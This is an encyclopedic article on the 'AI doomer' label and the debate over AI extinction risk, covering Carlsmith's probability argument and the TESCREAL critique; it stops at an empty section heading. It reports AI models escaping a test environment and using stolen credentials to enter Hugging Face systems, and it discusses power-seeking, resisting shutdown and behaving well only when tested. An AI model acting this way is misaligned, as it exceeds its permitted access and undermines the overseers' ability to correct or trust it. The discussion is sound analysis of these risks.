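# AI "Doomers": Forecast, Ideology and the Public Debate over Extinction Risk

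## What "doomer" means and how the word entered the AI debate

"AI doomer" is a mostly pejorative label for someone who thinks artificial intelligence may cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People given the label include some of the field's most decorated scientists, heads of AI companies, and a research community that worried about the danger long before chatbots became a product. Many of them have estimated the probability of such a catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, has given 10 to 20%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives more than 95%. Other experts think the danger is negligible. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has put the probability below 0.01%.

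A claim such as "there is a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity by 2100" is worded like a weather forecast, and listeners can dispute it or ask how the speaker arrived at it. But much of the audience takes it as a sign of which movement the speaker belongs to, who funds them, and which laws they want. In parts of the San Francisco Bay Area, people at parties may start a conversation by asking "What's your p(doom)?", meaning the other person's own probability that AI leads to an existential catastrophe. People outside those circles tend to be unimpressed by the number. King reports in *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) that people who want AI built as fast as possible commonly reply that such numbers are made up and meaningless.

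Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive work, though definitions vary. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. The basic worry is that someone will build a superintelligence before anyone has solved alignment, the system will pursue goals that nobody chose, and people will no longer be able to correct it or switch it off. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe loss of humanity's control over its future, so it covers some outcomes in which everyone survives.

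### One word for several beliefs

Someone can be called a doomer just for believing that extinction from AI is plausible enough to justify giving up some speed, money or freedom to release whatever one likes in order to prevent it. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can believe this, just as people insure houses that will probably never burn down. Many AI researchers and policy analysts hold this view, and so do several heads of the companies building the technology.

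Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI hold a much stronger view. They think extinction is the likely result of building superintelligence with anything like present methods, and that people should try to prevent it even though they will probably fail. A few go further, such as the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the probability at 99.9% or higher.

Merriam-Webster defines a *doomer* as "an extreme pessimist", often one who thinks that nothing can be done and that trying is futile. The entry mentions both AI and climate. But most people called doomers in the AI debate don't fit this definition. Fatalism is uncommon among those who warn of extinction from AI, including those who consider it most likely. They write books, lobby legislators and ask for treaties, which suggests they think something can be done.

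Even people close to the field disagree about what "doomer" means. One of them asked around at a party in 2023 and got three different answers. Some said it meant someone whose p(doom) is 80% or more, some said anyone seriously worried, even at 5%, and some said only the circle around MIRI. Rob Bensinger, who has worked at MIRI, later proposed separate names for separate ranges: "AGI risk fractionalists" below 2%, "AGI-wary" from about 2 to 20%, "AGI-alarmed" from 20 to 80%, and "AGI-grim" above that. These names have not caught on. They would have distinguished people by their estimates, but not by what they want done. "Doomer" covers both Paul Christiano, who puts the risk at around 50% and went to work for the US government's AI Safety Institute, and someone at 10% who might want AI development banned altogether.

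### From peak oil to AI

According to Merriam-Webster, "doomer" originally meant someone who pronounced a legal sentence, because a "doom" was once a judgment or a statute. By the late sixteenth century, the playwright Robert Greene was using the word for someone who foretold misfortune.

The modern usage comes from internet forums. By 2008 there were "doomers" in online groups devoted to peak oil, the idea that oil production would soon start its final decline and cause industrial society to collapse. Some used the name for themselves. Paul Chefurka, a Canadian, ran a website where he advised readers to eat lower on the food chain, modify their homes and think about not having children. In 2018 users of the message board 4chan made the Doomer a cartoon character, a man in his twenties who has given up. He was one of several caricatures whose names were based on "boomer". A year later the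 dispute over Jonathan Franzen's essay in *The New Yorker*, which argued that climate catastrophe could not be averted, brought the word to a general readership, and some people were soon calling themselves climate doomers.

Insiders in the AI debate were using "doom" vocabulary before their opponents came along. The notation "P(doom)" probably first appeared in a LessWrong comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on 25 May 2009. LessWrong is a forum for people interested in better reasoning, and much of the early thinking about AI risk took place there. The term remained half-joking shorthand for more than a decade. In April 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay on the forum proposing "death with dignity" as a goal, because he thought the odds of survival were so poor, and a disappointed reader accused him of "doomposting".

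The opponents appeared the next month, in May 2022, when a pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, to partly admiring and partly baffled replies, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. *Forbes* later identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of resources and funds a good deal of work on AI risk. Mockery was part of the project from the start. In a March 2023 online conversation, transcribed in *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, Jezos recalls that the founders bonded over "ripping on EAs and AI safety, and the hallmonitor complex".

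Effective accelerationists (e/acc) do not seem to have used "doomer" at first. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, published by Jezos and bayeslord in July 2022, targets "proponents of deceleration and AGI alarmists" and does not contain the word. "Decelerationist" was soon shortened to "decel", and by 2023 e/acc accounts were using "decel" and "doomer" side by side as insults. The first use of "AI doomer" is hard to date, but by the spring of 2023 the phrase had appeared in the headline of Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, a polemic against newspapers for bringing "AI Doomerism" into the mainstream.

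OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports that the letter also angered many researchers who study the harms AI already causes and who thought it focused on speculative ones.

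On 30 May 2023 another non-profit organisation, the Center for AI Safety, published the one-sentence, 22-word statement that made extinction mainstream news. Its signatories said that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", in the same class as preventing pandemics and nuclear war. They included Hinton, his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gives no probability or date, so a person who put the risk at 1% could have signed it. That breadth is why it attracted so many well-known names, and also why the list of signatories is poor evidence that any of them expects AI to cause human extinction. The subject has returned to the headlines repeatedly since, most recently when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026.

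The label spread to politics as AI became a political issue. In 2024, when the California legislator Scott Wiener proposed a bill to regulate AI, critics called its prominent backers "AI doomers". Two years later, David Sacks, the former White House AI and crypto czar, was blaming a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dim view of AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). His phrase extended the word from gloomy individuals to a funded network.

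### Who accepts the label, and what else to call people

Few people who are called doomers chose the name. TechTarget's *Beyond AI doomerism* quotes Spencer Kaplan, a Yale anthropologist who has spent time among AI safety researchers in the Bay Area, as saying he had never heard one of them "call themselves a doomer". It also quotes Brian Green, who directs technology ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center and describes the word as "a group signifier". Calling someone a doomer signals that the speaker belongs with the accelerationists and considers that person part of the other group.

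"Doomer" is usually an insult, but some people use it neutrally or for themselves. Around 2023, people in some of Berkeley's AI safety offices used it among themselves without hostility because they needed a short word for a cluster of views. Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, applied it to himself when he advertised an August 2025 conversation with Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, as "Vitalik vs. AI Doomer". Groups sometimes adopt an insult until it loses its force, but that has not happened with "doomer" on any scale. Some people who warn of extinction object to any such label, friendly or not, because they say it turns an opinion about evidence into an identity.

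It has been difficult to find a replacement for "doomer". "AI pessimist" is polite, but it applies equally well to Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who are severe critics of the AI industry and at least as critical of extinction warnings. "MIRI-style pessimist" is accurate for a small group, but outsiders would not understand it. Nevin Freeman proposed "AI prepper", which suggests survivalism. Yudkowsky, who felt that "AI safety" had come to mean other, more respectable topics, tried "AI notkilleveryoneism". A critic of the movement complained, fairly, that this left him a choice between an inaccurate name and a rude one, and said he would use the rude one until its members agreed on something better.

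The terms for the other side have problems too. People like LeCun are usually called "AI optimists", but that term would also fit a campaigner who thinks a treaty against superintelligence is within reach, or one of the few people who expect AI to replace humanity and look forward to it. "AI risk sceptic" is better because it names what the person doubts. "AI risk denier" has also been used, but it is a dismissive label for sceptics, as "doomer" is for people who worry about extinction.

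### The camps

AI safety is the research field and community concerned with preventing severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of control. According to a stereotype that Bristow and colleagues describe but take care not to endorse, people in this community see the problem as technical, believe the excitement about AI is justified, and are motivated by effective altruism and by longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. The stereotype leaves out how much people in the community tend to like technology. Kaplan found that the people he studied agreed that AI held great promise as well as great peril, but differed widely on how likely an AI takeover was.

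The AI ethics community is concerned mainly with harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and exploitation of labour. Its members generally see society and technology companies as the root of the problem, and many regard talk of extinction as a distraction. Schneier and Sanders (2023), in *AI Risks*, call them "reformers", in contrast to the "doomsayers" of AI safety, and largely side with the reformers. Bristow and colleagues attribute much of the dispute to a factual disagreement about whether autonomous systems beyond anyone's control will eventually be possible. AI safety people generally think they will be, whereas AI ethics people think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. The two communities also differ in their values. AI safety people tend to favour the greatest good of the greatest number, including future people, while AI ethics people tend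 to prioritise those who are worst off now. But both communities back many of the same regulations, and neither thinks that technology companies usually take their responsibilities seriously.

Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible and oppose restrictions on it. Proponents of e/acc start from physics, arguing that thermodynamics favours arrangements of matter that capture and use energy, such as life, intelligence and capitalism. They claim that competition among many variants finds the better arrangements and that central control suppresses the variety competition needs, so regulators should not interfere. Jezos and bayeslord write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence and life. An accelerationist who shares this view could agree with a MIRI researcher that machines will replace humanity, but disagree about whether that would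 be bad. Many people who use the e/acc label would not go that far. They think the danger is small and that markets are better than governments at handling it.

Plenty of researchers belong to none of these camps. LeCun is the best-known example. In 2023 he called on what he took to be a "silent majority" of AI scientists to speak up. He described them as people who do not believe in extinction scenarios, or who think engineers can make AI safe, and who want its code and models to be open to everyone. Bengio replied that the issue was prudence, not "believing" in scenarios, that nobody yet knew how to design powerful systems that were safe, and that open release would put dangerous tools in anyone's hands. Bengio is also hard to classify, because he spent his career building neural networks, yet Schneier and Sanders count him among the doomsayers. They also describe "warriors", who talk about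 AI in terms of national security and competition with China, some out of conviction and some for the money. Every camp has people on both sides of questions such as open release or the concentration of power in a few companies.

### Forecast and ideology

A forecast gives a probability for a defined event by a stated date, such as a 10% probability that AI will have caused human extinction by 2100. Anyone can score it once the outcome is known. Most published values of p(doom) don't meet that standard. Christiano gives a probability of roughly 50% that humanity will have irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and about 20% for extinction itself. Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who has worked at the UK's AI Security Institute, also gives 50%, but only on the condition that someone builds superintelligence. Both appear as "50%" in lists of p(doom)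 values. The one-sentence statement of 2023 recommends a priority, so it is not a forecast.

"Ideology" has at least three meanings in this debate, and people shift between them. In the neutral sense, it is a connected set of beliefs and values held by a group. The New Atlantis uses the word this way when it calls e/acc a "new tech ideology", and AI safety and AI ethics also have ideologies in this sense. In the critical sense, an ideology also serves its holders' interests while hiding that it does. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a similar charge when they group effective altruism, longtermism and five older futurist movements under the acronym TESCREAL and argue that the threat of extinction lets followers justify expensive or harmful projects.

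The third meaning is quasi-religious, a story of apocalypse and salvation told in technical terms. Thelot, in *The AI Apocalypse*, calls the prophesied catastrophe "no different than the ones of yesteryears" and infers that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of old anxieties. The warnings do resemble older prophecies, which may explain why they grip people. But the resemblance is weak evidence about whether they are true, since some prophesied disasters, such as plagues, did happen.

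A claim can be both a forecast and part of an ideology. Suppose a trade union's economist predicts that a factory will close within two years. She may believe it because of her politics, and the union may repeat it because frightened workers join unions. Her motives don't affect whether the factory closes, but they do affect how far to trust her until then, particularly if she has no record of earlier predictions. A forecast of human extinction that comes true can only be judged beforehand, because nobody will be around to score it afterwards. People therefore have a legitimate reason to ask who is warning them and why, though this can also be an easy way to avoid asking whether the warning is right.

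## The view that extinction warnings are a forecast

People who warn of extinction from AI generally want others to ask whether the warning is right before asking who is giving it. They describe it as a belief about the world, reached from premises anyone can examine, and say a critic should be able to point out which premise is wrong. Their argument depends mainly on four premises: developers are trying to build systems more capable than people; training does not reliably fix the goals those systems end up with; most goals give a capable planner reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown; and competition discourages developers from stopping when they see trouble.

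The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set out one of the most detailed versions of the forecast in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which he wrote while working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research. The report predates ChatGPT and its estimates are out of date, but people still argue over the steps in its reasoning.

### The argument step by step

Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that OpenAI defines AGI as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, so the company is open about aiming to exceed human ability. Carlsmith thinks this is achievable partly for physical reasons. A human brain has to fit in a skull and run on about 20 watts, with neurons that fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer can fill a warehouse and have a clock speed about ten million times faster. Speed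 alone doesn't make a machine intelligent, but it is hard to see why human ability would be the limit.

Carlsmith is worried about systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They model the world well enough to predict how gaining power would affect those objectives. He calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware".

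Whether anyone will build such systems is an empirical question. It would seem less likely if capabilities plateaued for a long time despite rising investment, or if narrow tools that don't plan met the economy's needs, a possibility that Carlsmith took seriously in 2021. Most developments so far have instead made it seem more likely. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached its goal of creating an "automated research intern".

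Many people object that software doesn't want anything. The mathematician and Fields medallist Timothy Gowers used to make this objection. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) recalls a three-hour recorded conversation with Yudkowsky in January 2025 in which he argued mainly that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill us. Gowers now classes his arguments from that period as "layer-1", meaning the ones that occur to people first and have well-known rejoinders. Carlsmith's definition contains one such rejoinder, because it mentions only plans and objectives. A program can pursue an objective without having feelings about it, as a chess program does when it defends its king.

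The step about training starts from the fact that developers adjust an enormous number of a system's internal values until its behaviour scores well on some measure, rather than writing goals into it. Many different goals could produce the same good scores. In *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), a podcast interview, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, says that AIs are "grown, not crafted" and compares training to human evolution, in which natural selection favoured whatever led our ancestors to reproduce, yet people invented contraception.

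There is some evidence for this from real systems. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an internal test environment and used stolen credentials to enter the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the models were looking for material about a cybersecurity benchmark on which OpenAI was evaluating them. As the argument predicts, they pursued a target by means their developer did not intend, but the incident does not show that they had any goal beyond the test.

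This step would be weaker if several generations of increasingly capable systems behaved well in unfamiliar situations. Carlsmith thought it plausible that training hard against visible power-seeking would help a lot, and he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before release. But a system that knows it is being tested has a reason to behave well whatever its goals are. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) therefore treats the claim that systems have this awareness as one that needs its own evidence. Clean test results are stronger evidence if researchers can also show that the system could not tell it was being tested, or can inspect its goals directly.

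The next claim is that an AI agent may seek power as a means to some other goal. Suppose a company sets an agent to improve crop yields over ten years. More computing power and money would help, and a shutdown would end the project. The agent therefore has reasons to acquire both and to prevent a shutdown, although nobody gave it the goal of surviving. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports that Hinton made the same point in September 2026, when he warned that an AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people". Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, in which contamination spreads and is hard to clean up but doesn't try to avoid being cleaned up.

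Carlsmith doubts that a sufficiently intelligent system would realise that harming people is wrong. If you program a system to lose at chess, he says, making it more intelligent won't lead it to see that it ought to win. An intelligent system may fully understand what people mean by "good" and still have no reason to pursue it.

This is the least empirical of the four steps, since it is mainly a claim about what planning involves. Some researchers have tried to prove versions of it as theorems, but the philosopher David Thorstad disputes how much those proofs establish in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. The claim also covers most goals rather than all of them, since a system whose only goal is to finish a task in the next ten minutes has little use for a data centre. Capable agents with long-running tasks would be evidence against the step if they routinely let operators switch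 them off when they could have prevented it, or if they ignored easy opportunities to gain access and money.

The last step in the argument is that competition pushes developers to keep going even when it isn't safe. If making a system safe takes money or reduces its capability, the more careful company falls behind. Axios quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, applying this reasoning to countries in September 2026. He said "We can't pause" because the Chinese won't. Axios also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote the same week that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on responsibly at full speed for much longer.

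But companies do sometimes slow down. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development after the Hugging Face break-in, and in late September it said it had held back a model more powerful than those it had released. Geoffrey Irving told Reuters that the companies were "overplaying the extent to which this is a pure coordination problem" and that anyone doing something very dangerous should just slow down (The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). If Irving is right, competition is weaker than the argument assumes, and the companies have less of an excuse for not slowing down. A costly slowdown by a leading company, or a treaty that countries could verify, would count as evidence against this step of the argument.

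Even if all four premises are true, extinction does not necessarily follow. People might notice the problem and correct it. Carlsmith expected a good number of "warning shots", smaller failures that alarm people into acting. But he also thought that a misaligned system might keep behaving well long after its release, until open defiance was worth the risk. The outcome his argument describes is permanent disempowerment, which people could survive.

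### How Carlsmith got to 5%

Carlsmith turned the argument into six conditions, all to be met by 2070, and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones held.

| Condition | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
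| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The product of 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 is about 5%. The 40% for disempowerment reflects the gap between causing a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas by his estimate, and taking control of the world.

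Because the numbers are multiplied, changing any of them changes the total in proportion. Someone who thinks alignment is probably hard might put 80% where Carlsmith put 40%, which doubles the total to about 10%, while someone who puts 10% there gets 1.3%. Even if AI progressed fast enough to make it certain that people could build APS systems by 2070, the total would rise only to 7.9%. Most of the room for disagreement is in whether developers can align the systems and whether people can recover from failures.

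But small changes to the probabilities add up if they go in the same direction. If each of the six conditions is given a 90% probability, the total is 53%. When Carlsmith tried his own low-end and high-end values, he got results from about 1% to about 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022, about a year after publishing the report, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The note announcing this gives a new total but leaves the six old figures in place, so readers can't tell which of them changed.

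Carlsmith writes that his premises are too loosely worded to "really 'forecast'" in the sense relevant to prediction markets, but that he gives numbers because a phrase like "significant risk" would be worse. A reader who disagrees can at least identify which estimate they dispute.

### The objection to multiplying

Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can make a risk look too small, an error Yudkowsky calls the "multiple stage fallacy". Most people are reluctant to give any one step a very high probability, so the more steps an argument has, the lower the result. Ten steps at 80% each give about 11%, whatever the subject. People also tend not to fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened when they estimate the later ones. If companies had already released AI systems that did a trillion dollars of damage, that would show people were handling AI badly, which ought to raise the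 probability that they fail at the next stage too.

Soares has a more basic complaint, which *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* summarises. Carlsmith's argument requires six things to all go wrong, whereas Soares thinks any one of several failures is enough. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* raises a related worry, that the report is framed around how people might avoid a catastrophe rather than how they would reach a state where catastrophe was extremely unlikely. The framing makes a large difference to the estimate. If survival requires four successes, each with an 80% chance given the ones before, the chance of all four is 41%. That leaves a 59% chance of ruin, even though each step is likely to succeed.

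Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid, so any error must be in the inputs or in routes to disaster that the list omits. Carlsmith accepts that it omits some, calls his figure a lower bound, and would add a percentage point or two for them. In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he responded to the objection that long chains of premises push estimates down. He replied that refusing to split a claim up is also risky, because it can hide how many things have to be true at once. He also redid the calculation with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%.

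That check is weaker than it looks, because he already knew the answer he had reached with six, and he says it probably does little to remove the bias. The objection works against anyone who treats 5% as a measurement, but it doesn't show that 59% is any better, because someone who lists the things that must go right can pad the list just as easily. To choose between the two lists, people would have to settle how much room for error developers have with powerful AI. One reader of the draft thought 5% was the bold figure, since it implies 95% confidence that there won't be a disaster.

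### Numbers, conditionals and plain warnings

People who accept much the same argument state their conclusions in different ways, and some give a probability. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction from AI at 10% or more in a video released in September 2026, and called that "ridiculously high". The non-profit Palisade Research collected the video along with testimony from other current and former AI company employees. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave a similar figure for the next decade that month.

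Hinton's 10 to 20% is the best-known number, and he has become more candid about where it comes from. Fortune reported on an earlier broadcast interview in which he said the probability of AI taking control was very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%, and that pretty much all experts could agree on that. 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), a Chinese report of his BBC interview in September, reports that he called 10% a not unreasonable estimate but added that nobody knows how to make a good one. He thought it would be silly to say 1%. He was more definite about timing. He once expected the danger in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now thinks it could come within ten.

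Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that same month that Hinton's figure was "not grounded on science" and that all of his predictions had been wrong. Hinton answered in *The Guardian* in October that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus after hearing it had a 10% chance of crashing. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports the exchange. Hinton's answer concedes something to Huang, because by his own account the most quoted number in the debate is closer to a judgement that the danger is too large to ignore than to a strict forecast.

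The case for caution may need only that judgement. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* makes what its author calls an "ultra-minimal" argument. Its premises are that superintelligence is only a matter of time, that there is at least a 1% chance it arrives within five years, and that nobody can be confident humanity would survive it for long. It concludes that people should not neglect the danger. The argument is hard to refute because its claims are so modest. Neither it nor the bus example settles how much to give up. Someone who lets a bus go by can wait for the next one, but a society that gives up advanced AI might also give up medicines and a good deal of wealth.

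Yudkowsky and Soares are far more definite, but their claim is conditional. The title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states its thesis, with "it" meaning a superintelligence made with anything like current methods. Soares has called building one a "death sentence" and wants a worldwide ban on the research. The book does not predict that everyone will die, so a reader could accept all of it and still be fairly optimistic if they expected governments to agree on a ban. The claim is also harder to score than a plain probability, because if a ban works, nobody will find out whether the claim was true.

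Carlsmith's table gives a rough idea of how confident Yudkowsky and Soares are. If someone has already built the systems, his other five conditions have a combined probability of about 8%. To reach 95%, each of the five would have to be about 99% likely. The comparison is inexact because a superintelligence would be more capable than an APS system needs to be. Yudkowsky and Soares would reject multiplying probabilities this way and say that there are many ways to fail and very few to succeed. Gowers thought their book was better than the reviews had led him to expect, but he remains too uncertain to argue for any particular position.

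Others warn without giving a probability. Paul Christiano has given percentages in the past, but in September 2026 he wrote of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). The headline warnings in Bengio's latest interviews don't include a probability either. In September he said that humanity was "losing control" of AI and needed guardrails like those on nuclear arms (RTL Today, 2026, *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP*). In November he told CBS News, "We're racing towards huge dangers."

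By using phrases like "meaningful risk" instead of a figure, speakers avoid arguments about where the figure came from, like the one Hinton had with Huang. These phrases also make disagreement harder to notice, because one listener might take "meaningful risk" to mean 2% and another 40%. Giving a number doesn't fully solve this. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others use it to mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control.

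### "Pacing the Frontier"

The largest warning from inside the industry gives no probabilities and doesn't mention extinction. *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, was signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg.

The signatories ask the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing "the frontier of automated AI development", because AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories see a "real risk" that capabilities will then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, while competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone.

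The signatories are asking for a way to slow AI development, but they leave open whether anyone should use it. The request does not require any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford, the head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signatories and told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but want to be able to have one later, with a third party to support it.

So a signature is decent evidence that someone takes loss of control seriously and accepts the premise about competition, but poor evidence of their p(doom). The comments some signatories added show the range of views the wording accommodates. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" and said that people must coordinate to slow it down in order to survive. Laura Weidinger of Google compared AI to electricity and wanted assurances on governance, safety and the public interest. The 2023 statement on extinction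 proposed less policy but named extinction as the outcome. Someone worried mainly about mass unemployment or cyberattacks would have had trouble signing the 2023 statement but could easily have signed this one.

### The reply to the charge of ideology

People who warn of extinction give two kinds of answer when critics call their view an ideology. One is that they are sincere. The employees in Palisade's videos, for example, said that their concern was real and not marketing. This answer helps somewhat against the charge that the warnings are a sales pitch, but very little against the charge of ideology, since most people who hold an ideology are sincere about it.

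Critics should judge the argument, not the group that makes it. Whether training fixes a system's goals depends on the training, not on who is worried about it or where they live. Gowers describes the debate as having layers, in which each first objection has a rejoinder and each rejoinder has an answer. Someone who dismisses the risk at the first layer still has to answer the second, and can't do so by describing the people who hold the view. Gowers came to the subject as an outsider who had always worried more about climate change, and he joined the advisory panel of a new safety institute because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who founded the institute, had announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety immediately after receiving a Fields Medal in 2026.

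Such recruits show that the argument can persuade clever people from outside the community, but not how often it does, because people who look into it and aren't persuaded seldom write about it.

The answer works better for the premises than for the probabilities. Readers can check whether AI agents resist shutdown, or whether companies slow down after an accident, but they cannot check Carlsmith's 40% for the difficulty of alignment in the same way, because it is his judgement and they have to trust it. Carlsmith wrote that the people he talked to most about AI risk were his friends and colleagues, who were "heavily selected" for being concerned about it, as he was himself. He expected this to distort his thinking in ways he could not fully correct. He also had a general sense that stories as specific as his usually turn out wrong. He tried to allow for both doubts in his estimate, and said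 that it was difficult.

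## The view that extinction warnings are an ideology

Carlsmith worried that his circle of friends and colleagues had distorted his estimate. Critics who call extinction warnings an ideology think such influences explain most of the belief, and have argued this in at least four ways. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace the warnings to older movements, including eugenics. Scholars of religion compare them with prophecies of the apocalypse. Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues have studied the forums, funding and research habits of the AI safety community. Other critics object to longtermism, because it can make a tiny chance of extinction outweigh almost anything else.

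### The TESCREAL genealogy

Torres, a former longtermist, began working with Gebru in late 2022 on a paper about the origins of the race to build AGI. In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, Torres recalls that the early drafts were practically unreadable because they named so many movements, so Torres made an acronym from the names of seven. The table draws on that essay and on Torres's earlier account in Truthdig, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*.

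| Movement | Central idea | A link that Torres stresses |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Technology should re-engineer people, perhaps into a new "posthuman" species | Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist, was president of the British Eugenics Society |
| Extropianism | Perpetual progress and self-transformation | Yudkowsky and the futurist Ray Kurzweil both took part |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will soon bring a break in history | Yudkowsky and Kurzweil founded the Singularity Summit with the investor Peter Thiel |
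| Cosmism (the modern kind) | Humans will merge with machines and spread through the universe | Its founder, Ben Goertzel, worked at Yudkowsky's institute and popularised the term "AGI" |
| Rationalism | People can learn to reason and decide better | Yudkowsky founded its main forum, LessWrong |
| Effective altruism | People should do the most good they can with what they have | Its co-founder Toby Ord had already written a defence of transhumanism with the philosopher Nick Bostrom |
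| Longtermism | Effects on the far future matter most | Bostrom helped to found it, and it grew up among effective altruists |

Gebru and Torres published *The TESCREAL Bundle* in 2024. In a summary with the same title, Jaiswal (2025) explains that they used the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting on who funds whom, and histories of eugenics. Early eugenicists wanted to improve the "human stock" by controlling who had children. From the 1990s, genetic engineering raised the prospect of improving it within one generation, and Gebru and Torres see transhumanism as a continuation of the same project. They also find the early eugenicists' prejudices in the new movements, including a preoccupation with IQ.

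Gebru and Torres infer that hope for AGI and fear of it come from the same vision of the future. Torres says people first wanted a superintelligence to create a technological paradise, and as the goal came closer, some of them began to worry that it would kill everyone instead. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems with a defined purpose instead of AGI because, they argue, nobody can design adequate tests for a machine that is supposed to do everything. They also accuse companies of using talk of safety to avoid accountability.

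Most of the historical links are documented, since the same few people appear in one movement after another. James Hughes, who runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, nonetheless called the theory a conspiracy theory. In Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), they argue for a different, less "bourgeois" futurism. Torres replies that Hughes and Sennesh wrote their article before the paper existed and relied on a handful of social media posts. Torres has the stronger argument, because the theory can be true without anyone having conspired.

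A more damaging objection is that people can hold some of these beliefs without the others. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, accepts that Yudkowsky and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen share assumptions that most people would find strange, much as Republicans and Democrats would seem alike to a medieval peasant. But an effective altruist may worry about AI without being a transhumanist. Torres's definition has also changed. In 2023 a "TESCREAList" was anyone linked to more than one of the seven movements. In the later essay it is someone who wants humanity to create a posthuman species, which excludes people who fear extinction because they want humanity to continue much as it is. Torres says that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist, and a reader of the essay guessed that 5 to 10% of the adults there are, but neither estimate is based on a survey.

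Torres considers the worldviews of Yudkowsky and Guillaume Verdon, the founder of e/acc, almost identical. Both want superintelligence eventually and want its descendants to colonise the universe, though Yudkowsky insists that superintelligence must first share human values. If Torres is right, their shared ideology may explain why both men care so much about superintelligence, but it can't explain why Yudkowsky expects it to kill everyone if companies build it now while Verdon wants it as soon as possible.

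### Apocalypse and salvation

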